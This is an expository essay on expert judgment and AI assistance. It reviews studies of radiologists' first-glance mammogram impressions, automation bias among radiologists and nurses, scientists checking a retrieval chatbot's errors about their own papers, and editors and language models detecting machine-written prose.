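Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, ran four experiments, each with 9 to 15 radiologists. A mammogram appeared for half a second, then a white outline of the breast replaced it. The radiologist rated the image from 0 (certainly recall this patient for more tests) to 100 (certainly normal). If the image had shown a whole breast, the radiologist also marked on the outline where the problem seemed to be.

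The ratings were better than chance, but the marks were not. Radiologists could tell that something was wrong without knowing where it was. The researchers altered the images in several ways to find out what the radiologists were responding to:

| Image | Possible explanation it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two breasts from different women | A difference between the two breasts | Worse than with a matching pair, but above chance |
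| One breast | A difference between the two breasts | Above chance, even for a healthy breast when the cancer was in the other one |
| Blurred image, or fine detail only | Large shapes or fine texture | Fine detail was about as good as the full image, and blurring was much worse |
| Patch showing about an eighth of a breast | A lucky glance at the tumor | Above chance, even for patches without a tumor |

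Breast density was another possible explanation, because dense tissue raises the risk of cancer. Other radiologists rated the density of the same images, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the first impressions. Evans and colleagues acknowledged that a larger experiment might still find a connection.

### Measuring sensitivity with d′

The researchers scored the radiologists with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which combines the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

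d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, so z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(30%) is −0.524. A radiologist who recalls 70% of the women with cancer and 30% of the women without it has a d′ of 0.524 − (−0.524), or about 1.05, while someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

In one of the experiments, the radiologists' average d′ for ordinary pairs of mammograms was 1.06. Several combinations of hits and false alarms give roughly this value:

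| Radiologist | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to recall | 41% | 10% |
| Balanced | 70% | 30% |
| Quick to recall | 85% | 50% |

All three are equally good at telling the two groups of women apart, and differ only in how readily they recall someone. Because d′ measures the first ability separately from the readiness to recall, it is useful for judging whether a cue has helped. In the invented example of 1,000 scan reports, the tool found ten more errors with either cue, but cue A raised d′ from 1.5 to 2.1 while cue B lowered it to 1.1.

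A d′ of about 1 is much too low for diagnosis. About 3 in 1,000 women who attend screening have breast cancer. The balanced radiologist in the table would recall two of those three and about 300 of the women without cancer. In normal screening, radiologists recall about 100 women in 1,000.

The signal was weaker in images without a tumor. d′ was about 0.6 for a healthy breast when the woman's other breast had cancer, and between 0.33 and 0.40 for patches without a tumor. Combining n independent signals of equal strength multiplies d′ by √n, so eight such patches would give a d′ between 0.93 and 1.13. A faint abnormality throughout the breast could therefore account for most of what the radiologists saw in a whole image.

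Radiologists may be able to detect breast cancer before a tumor is visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 breast specialists 200 images of single breasts for half a second each. The specialists scored each image for abnormality, and the researchers calculated how often a specialist scored an image from a woman who had or later developed cancer higher than a normal one. Guessing would give 50%. The median was 81% for images containing a cancer, 65% for the opposite breast, and 55.5% for earlier mammograms with no visible sign of the cancer that developed later. Twenty of the 23 specialists scored above 50% on these earlier mammograms, but an advantage this small would be little help in judging one patient.

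More time doesn't seem to help radiologists predict breast cancer risk from an image. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, found no consistent difference between radiologists who saw an image for half a second and those who had unlimited time. The radiologists did better than untrained people, so the skill depends partly on experience.

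### Why an interview would probably miss the signal

The chick sexer Heimer Carlson could circle the part of a picture that mattered, which let two psychologists work out the cue. A radiologist with only a first impression can't mark a location this way. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* explains this with a theory that vision uses two pathways. A selective pathway recognizes one object at a time and can guide the eyes to it. A nonselective pathway takes in properties of the whole scene, such as its texture, without picking out any object, so an impression from it would not include a location.

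Nobody in these experiments asked the radiologists for their reasons. If asked, a radiologist might well have mentioned asymmetry or density. Both are plausible textbook answers, but neither explained the results. Some radiologists might have answered correctly, though Nisbett and Wilson's work gives reason to doubt it. Wolfe told WBUR that even people in his own field would have expected to find the signal in the blurred images.

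Evans and colleagues learned more by changing the image and checking whether experts still had the impression. This method can identify a cue that experts can't describe, but only roughly. "Something in the fine texture, all over the breast" is more informative than "I just know it's bad" but still too vague to teach to a trainee or write into a program.

A program might not need a description, since it can learn from examples. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* found that computer measurements of a whole mammogram predict how abnormal it looks to radiologists at first glance. The program may have found the same signal the radiologists respond to, or something that tends to occur with it. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* found that the first-glance signal adds to what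 people and machines find when they inspect a mammogram in detail, which suggests that those machines had not already learned everything in the signal.

### Radiologists given false ratings

A radiologist's own impression can protect a patient from an AI error only if the radiologist trusts it over the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion even against contrary evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a rating they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

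| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's advice was correct. Experience helped mainly when the advice was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists made mistakes more than half the time. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the AI got right would miss most of the benefit of experience.

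*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that this experiment used no working AI system, so the results describe how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. The high error rate was also artificial. It is hard to know which way this affects the results, because people might learn to distrust a system that is often wrong, or stop checking one that is almost never wrong.

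Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a real commercial AI product in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the breast screening program of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without the AI and read them again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cancer-free mammograms that it had flagged.

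On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). Memory of the first session can't explain the drop, since remembering a case would normally help.

The false-alarm rate on the 14 wrongly flagged mammograms also fell, from 79% to 61%. It is odd that wrong AI suggestions would make readers more accurate. The AI may have made them less willing to recall anyone, which would reduce both hits and false alarms. If so, the AI's mistakes only partly explain the missed cancers.

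The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, readers paused to look at something 0.44 times per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to this reduced search (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). But a 6% drop in pauses seems small next to a 45% drop in detected cancers, so some readers may have looked at the tumor and dismissed it. This matters for elicitation because a reader who noticed a suspicious area but deferred to the AI might be able to describe it if asked right away, while one who never looked at it could not.

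### Whether it helps to read the image first

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, and his colleagues, who tested whether radiologists resist wrong AI advice better if they judge the image first. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the wrong advice in 36% of the altered cases. When they read the image first, they still changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 34%.

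In a later session, the radiologists also saw heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. The two rates fell to 18% and 17%. The heatmaps may have helped, but all the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice, so practice may also have contributed. When the AI's rating came first, without a heatmap, even the two most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 30% of the altered cases, compared with 42% for the two least experienced.

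### Advice that radiologists resist

Experts seem better at rejecting a false alarm from an AI than at finding something it missed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* studied nine people reading brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Of the scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% unremarkable without the AI's marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable either way.

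This may be because a mark gives the reader a specific place to check. An experienced reader can look there and recognize a harmless branch of the artery. When the AI fails to mark a tumor, the reader has to search the whole image to find the mistake.

Radiologists can also be too skeptical of AI. DOTmed reports on a Swedish screening trial with about 55,000 women, in which AI served as a third reader alongside two radiologists. The radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged, even though the AI identified cancer at a higher rate. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI system. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came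 from the AI, so people sometimes defer more to other people than to a machine.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas. But radiologists can improve on average while doing much worse on the cases the AI gets wrong, which are the cases human oversight is meant to catch.

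### Nurses tested with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University, who study how people work with machines, developed a method for measuring this loss. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo describe it as evaluating people and a machine together as the task gets harder. Testers look separately at cases where the machine does well, moderately well and badly, rather than averaging over all cases.

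An invented example shows why the average can mislead. Suppose an AI system makes people 60% better at a task when it is right and 110% worse when it is wrong, and it is right 90% of the time. On average, people improve by 43% (0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 110), and a hospital that saw only this figure would probably buy the system.

Morey, Rayo and Woods describe their largest test in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten real cases from intensive care, with a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, under four conditions:

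- no help from AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient, with 10 as the highest rating. They performed well if they were more concerned about patients who went on to have an emergency than about those who didn't. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

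The percentages compare how well participants separated the two groups of patients, so a loss can exceed 100%. Suppose that without AI they gave emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others an average of 4, a gap of 3 points. If they did 60% better, the gap would grow to 4.8. If they did 100% worse, they would rate both groups the same. At 120% worse, they would be slightly more worried about the patients who were fine.

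The participants could often have done better alone. They found some cases easy without AI that the algorithm got wrong, but when they saw its misleading predictions for those cases, they got them wrong too. Further analysis suggested that they did not reliably recognize which predictions were wrong. People using an AI system therefore won't necessarily avoid its mistakes, nor will it necessarily prevent theirs, just because the two make different ones.

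Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the data they highlighted didn't support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Pesapane's heatmaps were more successful, perhaps because a radiologist can check a highlighted area against the image. One experiment tested six radiologists and the other tested mostly students, so it is too early to say when explanations help.

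This test is also limited as evidence about experts because it included students and only 12 licensed nurses. None of the participants could look at a patient. A nurse at the bedside has other evidence, including the "look of the baby" that Militello's nurses relied on, and might be harder to mislead.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

A chatbot gives advice in sentences instead of a score or a mark, so its wording and length could also affect whether people notice a mistake. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 answers to reasoning questions to 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare. ChatGPT had written each answer as an explanation followed by a conclusion. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the explanation, so a careful reader could have seen that the two didn't match.

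The answers were between 42 and 150 words long, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The first two columns below come from their statistical estimates, and the third follows from the formula for d′:

| Answer length | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% | 21% | 0.3 |

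With short answers, participants were no better than chance at telling right from wrong. They did best with medium-length answers, but this is weak evidence that medium length helps. Only seven answers were wrong, so each group contained just a few of them, and one unusually easy question could have produced the difference. The estimates were also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 71% for wrong answers of medium length.

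The low overall detection rate is more convincing. In two of the three groups, participants accepted about 70% or more of the wrong answers, even though their task was to judge whether each answer was correct. But they weren't specialists in the subjects of the questions, and an expert might notice a factual error more easily than a conclusion that doesn't follow.

### Experts' answers and the work behind them

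If experts are unreliable when an AI system advises them, developers might instead collect experts' judgments in advance and train the system on those. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf studied the results of this approach by observing managers at a major American hospital who were evaluating five AI tools. Each tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them.

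When the managers looked for an explanation, they found that the labels were uncertain. Lebovitz and her colleagues call the conclusion recorded in a label *know-what* and the practices experts use to reach it *know-how*. A radiologist who is unsure about a scan can compare it with the patient's earlier scans, read the medical history or ask a colleague. A label such as "suspicious" records neither these steps nor how unsure she was. A tool trained on such labels learns to reproduce the conclusions without the practices experts use to deal with doubt, and testing it against similar labels won't reveal this.

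The problem is most serious when developers have nothing better than an expert's opinion to train and test on. For many mammograms, they can use outcomes instead, because a biopsy or several years of follow-up eventually shows whether the woman had cancer. Experts' labels can also reflect knowledge that the experts can't put into words. For example, a model might learn from the labels to detect the image texture that gives an expert a first impression. But it wouldn't ask for more information when an image is unclear unless someone designed it to.

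### Recording a judgment before the AI gives its own

Deference to AI makes it harder to find out what experts know. A radiologist who accepted an AI's wrong answer can't tell an interviewer how she recognized the error, because she didn't. She probably wouldn't mention the case, because she would remember it as routine. Her label for the case is also unreliable, and if developers train a new model on ratings that radiologists made after seeing an AI's suggestions, the new model may learn the old one's mistakes.

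In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane recommends that residents form an opinion before opening the AI's output and write a line about every disagreement. His own experiment suggests that reading first does little to protect the final decision, since radiologists gave up correct answers almost as often as they followed the AI from the start. But if radiologists write down their first reading, researchers would have a record of their independent judgment even when they later abandon it.

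A log of disagreements, like the corrections that pathologists gave their rule-based system, contains only the errors that someone noticed. Pesapane calls automation bias "invisible from the inside", so asking experts when they deferred is unlikely to reveal the rest. Taib's experiment suggests a better way to find them. Because each reader saw the same mammograms with and without AI, the researchers could identify cancers that a reader had found alone and then missed when using the AI. An interviewer could show the reader one of those images, with the mark she had made when reading alone, and ask what she had seen there.

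## Scientists who checked a chatbot's answers about their own papers

Scientists should be harder to fool about their own papers than the professionals who accepted most of ChatGPT's wrong conclusions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues from the University of Minnesota and NASA's Langley Research Center had scientists check a chatbot's answers about papers they had written. The researchers turned the errors these scientists found into a checklist, then gave it to other scientists to see whether it would show them errors they had missed.

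The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model:

1. The program converts the question and every sentence in the papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. It picks the 12 sentences closest in meaning to the question.
3. It adds key phrases from those sentences to the question and searches again, until it has 60 sentences.
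4. A language model, Mixtral 8x7B, writes an answer from these sentences and cites its sources. Its instructions tell it to admit when the sentences don't contain the answer.

The model therefore never read a whole paper, and it could not see the figures.

### From 68 answers to a list of errors

In the first phase, two scientists on the research team wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers and commented on each answer. One worked on aeroacoustics, the study of noise from moving air, and the other on ways of testing materials without damaging them. Each scientist then labeled the comments on their own questions with short codes, and a language-model developer did the same for all 68 questions. Together they used 49 different codes. Both the scientists and the developer used 20 of them, only the scientists used 15, and only the developer used 14.

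The paper's list of scientist-only codes has 14 entries rather than 15, and four of those are praise, such as "accurate" and "thorough". Several others concern whether an answer would mislead a reader. The developer-only codes include technical faults, such as a missed figure, but also "missed main point", which sounds like something an expert would notice first.

The developer was labeling the scientists' comments, so the scientists had already found the errors. This phase therefore shows that the two professions describe errors differently, but it can't show how many errors a developer would find alone. In one answer, the chatbot described the testing of a microphone array but left out the main early test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. The scientist coded this as incomplete and chronological, and the developer coded it as "lacks detail" and "crucial information missing".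 Both recorded the omission, but only the scientist recorded that it concerned the sequence of tests.

The whole team then met three times, for two hours each, and merged the codes into 20 error patterns in seven categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | The general idea is right but the numbers are wrong |
| Hallucination | The chatbot invents a citation, a term or a measurement |
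| Incomplete answer | The paper's main point is missing |
| Question interpretation | The chatbot answers a different question |
| Synthesis | The answer summarizes several papers one by one without connecting them |
| Formatting | The answer is too long or uses the wrong symbols |
| System failure | The chatbot says that information is missing when it is in the paper |

They dropped "misleading" because many different errors can mislead a reader. That makes the list tidier, but it removes the scientists' judgment about which errors would do the most harm.

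### What ten other scientists caught

For the second phase, the researchers recruited ten more scientists and engineers at Langley, with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. In a two-hour session, they read the chatbot's answers for the first time while thinking aloud, which Ericsson and Simon considered a fairly reliable way to learn what someone is attending to. Then they went over the answers again with the checklist. The checklist had 34 questions according to the paper's text, but the printed version has 31, including "Are referenced pages, papers, sections, tables, or figures real?"

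This table shows how many of the ten reported some of the errors:

| Error | Reading freely | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Disjointed answer | 8 | 1 |
| Contradicted itself | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed up references | 4 | 0 |
| Left out a relevant paper | 1 | 2 |
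| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Fabricated citation details | 1 | 8 |

The last column seems to count only new discoveries. Otherwise, the zero in the first row would mean that all ten scientists had stopped seeing misinterpretations they had just pointed out.

Without help, the scientists were good at noticing when an answer got their work wrong, but they rarely noticed invented sources. One noticed fabricated citation details by chance, because the incorrect name was the scientist's own. Only one of the ten set out to check the citations.

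The checklist made a large difference here, although the paper is inconsistent about how large. The table counts eight scientists who found fabricated citation details with the checklist, but the text names only five. The same passage names three others who found related problems, such as references to missing tables or information credited to the wrong source, and the table may include them in its count. Even the safer figure of five is the largest for any error in the second pass.

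An author can compare a claim about her experiment with what she remembers doing, but few people remember the page numbers or DOI of a paper they cited years ago. A fabricated citation also looks like a real one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the scientists didn't know how often chatbots invent citations, and that checking takes time. The checklist only had to prompt the scientists to check the citations, not teach them how to judge one.

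### Two errors and the cues that exposed them

One scientist asked whether a mathematical shortcut would make predictions of "BVI noise" less accurate. BVI stands for blade-vortex interaction, which happens when a helicopter's rotor blade meets the swirling air left by another blade. The chatbot expanded BVI as "Boundary Value Problem" and wrote several paragraphs about a part of the noise equations called the monopole term.

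The scientist noticed at once that the chatbot had wrongly expanded "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem." Spotting this error takes very little expertise, since the initials don't match. The second cue was that BVI noise belongs to a different part of the equations, the dipole term, which covers noise from the forces on the blade. Recognizing this takes some knowledge of acoustics, but it shows that the explanation was wrong as well as the name.

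The other error is harder to see. A scientist who had compared an air traffic simulation with real data asked how the team had reconciled the differences between the two outputs "to allow a legitimate comparison". The chatbot replied that the team had improved the simulation until its airport could handle as many arrivals per hour as the real one, and listed three improvements. The scientist rejected this answer because the question was about the data. Simulations and real-world tools present their results in different forms, the scientist explained, and "we had to normalize them so that we could compare them."

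The scientist noticed the error because the answer didn't match what they remembered doing. A reader who had not worked on the project could easily have accepted the answer, because improving a simulation is also a way of reconciling it with reality. Whether the answer counts as wrong depends partly on what the scientist meant by the question. In another case, the research team accepted an answer based on a different reading of the question than the question's writer intended, so telling a misreading from a reasonable alternative was a matter of judgment.

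### How the scientists tested the chatbot

The scientists began testing the chatbot when they wrote their questions. One scientist combined an easy part with a very hard part, "swinging for the fences to see if it can understand". Another wrote misleading questions to see whether the chatbot would go along with a false assumption. They all checked the answers against the papers and were strict about numbers, equations and technical terms. Several also compared the chatbot with commercial ones they had used.

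The scientists sometimes changed their minds about an error. One decided that the wording of the question might have caused an unexpected answer. They also disagreed about what made a good answer. Some wanted full technical detail, which others found wordy.

Most of the scientists valued answers that acknowledged the chatbot's limits. One scientist used the phrase "a very virtuous response" for an answer which stated that the chatbot couldn't read a figure and offered no guess at the numbers. But such acknowledgments can also be wrong. Another scientist received an answer stating that a paper gave no specific numerical results, when they were in a table on page 8. In the first phase, an answer stated that a paper did not give the design of a microphone array, although the whole paper was about that design. An author recognizes such an answer as false immediately, while another reader might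 trust the chatbot more because of it.

### Whether the checklist deserves the credit

The scientists always used the checklist second, so they might have found more errors just by rereading the answers. The study had no group that reread them without the checklist. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015) compared checking with and without a checklist in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*. In their study, 16 doctors training in cardiology interpreted 12 difficult electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The doctors then checked half of their interpretations against a list of six features, such as rate and rhythm, and the other half after being told only to check their work.

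They had made about 1.5 errors per recording. The checklist reduced this by an average of 0.27 (about 18%), and a second look without it by 0.04 (about 3%). Checking took 32 seconds with the list and 21 without it, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time. In an earlier experiment with a simulated patient, the same group found that a checklist helped when doctors could examine the patient again, but not when they went through it from memory.

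These results and the pattern of errors at Langley make it less likely that rereading alone explains what happened there. On the first reading, five scientists had reported no contradictions and six had reported no mixed-up references. The checklist asked about both, but nobody reported a new case of either. However, the answers they checked may have contained no more of these errors.

*Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists* found no significant improvement when primary care pediatricians used a checklist to look for signs of dangerous heart conditions in children's electrocardiograms. It suggests that a checklist may not be enough for people who lack the relevant expertise. Some questions on the Langley checklist probably require expertise too, such as whether an answer leaves out a major point, but anyone with access to a library catalog can check whether a citation is real.

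The study also counted scientists rather than errors, so a scientist who found one fabricated citation counts the same as one who found ten. It had no independent record of which answers were faulty, so the hit rate and false-alarm rate are unknown. False alarms are a real possibility because the checklist has 31 questions. Applying them all to 12 answers would take 372 judgments, and the scientists found the checklist tiring.

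### Readers who didn't write the papers

Most people who ask a chatbot about a paper didn't write it, and often they haven't read it. One of the scientists worried that such people couldn't tell when an answer had ignored an important section.

Software could warn readers when a chatbot's answer makes claims that its source papers don't support, or leaves out claims that they make. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits both the answer and the papers into individual claims, matches them, and marks the unsupported and omitted ones. Twenty-six NASA researchers tested it on answers drawn from four papers on Mars exploration, with which they had little or no familiarity. Each researcher edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary links to sources.

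The researchers trusted the language model less with PaperTrail, rating it 3.68 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.22 without it. But they edited the drafts about as much either way. The average similarity between the original and edited drafts, where 1 means unchanged, was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found PaperTrail harder to use, and they had been asked to aim for about 20 minutes per task.

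Similarity to the draft is a crude measure of reliance, because someone who corrected the one number that mattered would seem to have relied on the draft almost completely. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped people correct more errors, but it suggests that a tool can make readers suspicious without getting them to act much on their suspicions.

### Which errors a program could check

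Mixtral 8x7B came out in 2023, and current models are far more capable. The team chose it because it could run on local computers, as some security rules require, and because they could inspect each step to see where an error came from. Some of the errors were due to this setup. A system limited to 60 sentences will often miss a relevant section, whereas current models can read whole papers, including the figures. The study is therefore a poor guide to how often current chatbots make each error.

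The scientists' neglect of citations depends less on the model, and could even get worse as models improve and people check them less.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues think that programs could partly check four kinds of error:

| Error | Possible check |
|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Look up each citation in a digital library |
| Invented page, section, table or figure number | Compare it with the paper |
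| Wrong mathematical symbol | Compare it with the symbols in the paper |
| False claim that information is missing | Search the paper for the information |

They think it is much harder to automate the detection of invented technical content, missed main points, poor synthesis and misread questions, because this requires understanding the field or what the person asking wanted to know. They also warn that a language model used as a judge might overlook fabricated citations, as the scientists did. That could happen if someone simply asked a model to grade the answer, but a program could avoid it by looking up every citation.

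A current model could probably check more than the table suggests. The expansion of BVI is standard terminology in helicopter acoustics. In another answer, the chatbot listed reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion as the ways a diffractive optic works but left out diffraction, an omission a model could correct from general physics. The air traffic error is harder to check. A model might find the normalization step if the paper describes it, but it would also have to work out that the question was about the form of the data. The author is most needed to explain what she meant by a question, which results she considers central, and anything she did but didn't write down.

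AI judges of synthesis may also make the same mistakes as each other. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared experts with two language models as judges of AI-written literature reviews. The models agreed with each other on more than 70% of comparisons for every quality assessed, even where they agreed poorly with the experts. This is probably because both gave too much weight to polished writing and too little to whether the cited papers supported the claims. A second AI judge with the same bias would add little protection against these mistakes.

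The scientists' questions could also help automated failure search by showing developers what to ask. Martin-Boyle and colleagues sorted all 188 questions from both phases into 11 types. Questions about methods and critical evaluation produced many of the errors, but perhaps only because they were the most common types. Questions about procedures are a better starting point, though there were only nine. Incomplete answers made up 44% of the errors on these questions and synthesis problems 33%, apparently because the chatbot had to collect steps from different parts of a paper. A developer could write many more questions of this kind and check whether each answer includes every step.

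### Developers who took over from the experts

The Langley scientists judged every answer themselves, but few development teams can have experts do that. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers at a university built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Szymanski spent 12 weeks as a member of the team.

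The three developers first wrote their own criteria for good advice, using best practices they found online. They decided these were too generic, so they held three workshops, each with two teaching experts. The experts made the criteria more descriptive. They also compared their own opinions of the chatbot's answers with a language model's ratings and clarified the wording where the two disagreed. But they couldn't see how a change in wording would affect the ratings, so most of their edits were small. One expert had trouble remembering that the task was to improve the criteria, not the chatbot.

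The developers then asked experts to rate conversations with the chatbot. The experts had to read each conversation, decide which criteria applied and justify every rating, and this soon proved too tedious. The developers believed the workshops had taught them how the experts would judge, so they took over the rating together with the language model.

In both projects, experts grew tired of detailed checking and contributed things the developers had not. The Langley developer worked from experts' comments on every answer, while the university's developers had to recognize the errors themselves. Szymanski and colleagues don't describe any test of whether the developers found the same errors as the experts. One developer guessed that expert input could raise the quality of the criteria from six out of ten to about nine. The team could have measured the benefit by having developers and experts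 rate the same conversations separately, before and after the workshops.

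## Readers and editors who recognize machine-written prose

People who recognize machine-written prose judge where a text came from, while editors who improve it judge how good the writing is. Neither skill is the same as finding factual errors, because a dull article full of words that chatbots overuse can still be accurate. But these experts wrote down their cues, and researchers gave those cues to language models. The researchers could then compare the same model with and without the experts' help, which the developers of the teaching chatbot never did.

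### Five readers and 300 articles

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took 150 articles from American publications and had language models write a counterpart to each from its title, subtitle and length. They divided the 300 articles into five batches of 60 and used a different model or method to write the AI articles in each batch. Readers decided whether a person or an AI had written each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted clues and explained their decision, all without being told which answers were right.

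Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing judged the first batch, though one of them used chatbots every day for other work. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, but their average confidence was 4.0. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants also could not tell AI-written news from human-written news, whichever of six models had produced it.

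A fifth person, who edited AI-written text every day, got almost everything right. The researchers therefore recruited ten more people who worked as writers or editors and often used language models. Five of them passed a short test on difficult articles, and four of those then scored at least 90% on the whole batch. The other five recruits failed the short test, so the experience credited in the paper's title was not enough by itself.

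These four and the daily editor became the experts and judged the other four batches. By majority vote, they misjudged one of the 300 articles, an AI-written one. They had no formal training in detection, but people who edit AI drafts for a living usually know where the drafts came from, so they had probably seen many labeled examples.

### What experts and novices noticed

Vocabulary came up in 53% of the experts' explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. Novices considered some of the same features but often misunderstood what they meant:

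| Feature | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Suspected any fancy or uncommon word | Looked for particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Grammar | Expected people to write more correctly than AI | Expected AI to make fewer mistakes than people |
| Tone | Suspected any neutral text | Looked for formal, flowery writing with an uplifting end |

Unlike beginners at chick sexing, who didn't know where to look, these novice readers often looked in the right place but drew the wrong conclusion. Advice to "pay attention to the grammar" would not have helped them, because a useful cue has to include what the feature indicates.

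Some of the experts' cues were more specific. Journalists readily repeat "says", while the models tended to vary it with words like "notes" and "explains". The people quoted in AI articles tended to sound like each other and like the article itself. Only one expert noticed the names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. Because the five experts relied on different clues, what one of them missed rarely decided the vote.

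*Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) also collects labels people use when they identify AI writing. Many are shortcuts to Wikipedia's guidance, which covers typical vocabulary, dashes and groups of three. Others, such as "LLM-like language", repeat the verdict without giving a reason for it, much as the NICU nurses' "look of the baby" did.

### Giving the guidebook to a language model

Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of clues and combined the lists into a guidebook. They then asked GPT-4o to classify the 300 articles with and without it. In some of the tests, GPT-4o also had to reason aloud, meaning that it wrote out an explanation with its answer. The d′ values follow from the formula used for the radiologists:

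| GPT-4o's instructions | GPT-4o and Claude articles found | o1-pro articles found | Disguised o1-pro articles found | Overall hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidebook | 88 of 90 | 17 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 71% | 7% | 2.1 |
| Guidebook | 89 of 90 | 24 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 76% | 9% | 2.1 |
| Reasoning aloud, no guidebook | 58 of 90 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 |
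| Reasoning aloud with guidebook | 90 of 90 | 26 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 78% | 10% | 2.1 |

The guidebook raised GPT-4o's hit rate from 71% to 76%, or to 78% when the model also wrote out its reasoning. But false alarms rose too, and d′ stayed the same, so the guidebook mostly made GPT-4o more likely to call an article AI-written.

The guidebook helped more than the average suggests on articles by o1-pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI. With it, GPT-4o found 24 of these articles instead of 17 and raised only one more false alarm. The guidebook could hardly help with the GPT-4o and Claude articles, because GPT-4o already found nearly all of them. The o1-pro result looks like transfer, but a batch with 30 articles of each kind is too small to measure it precisely.

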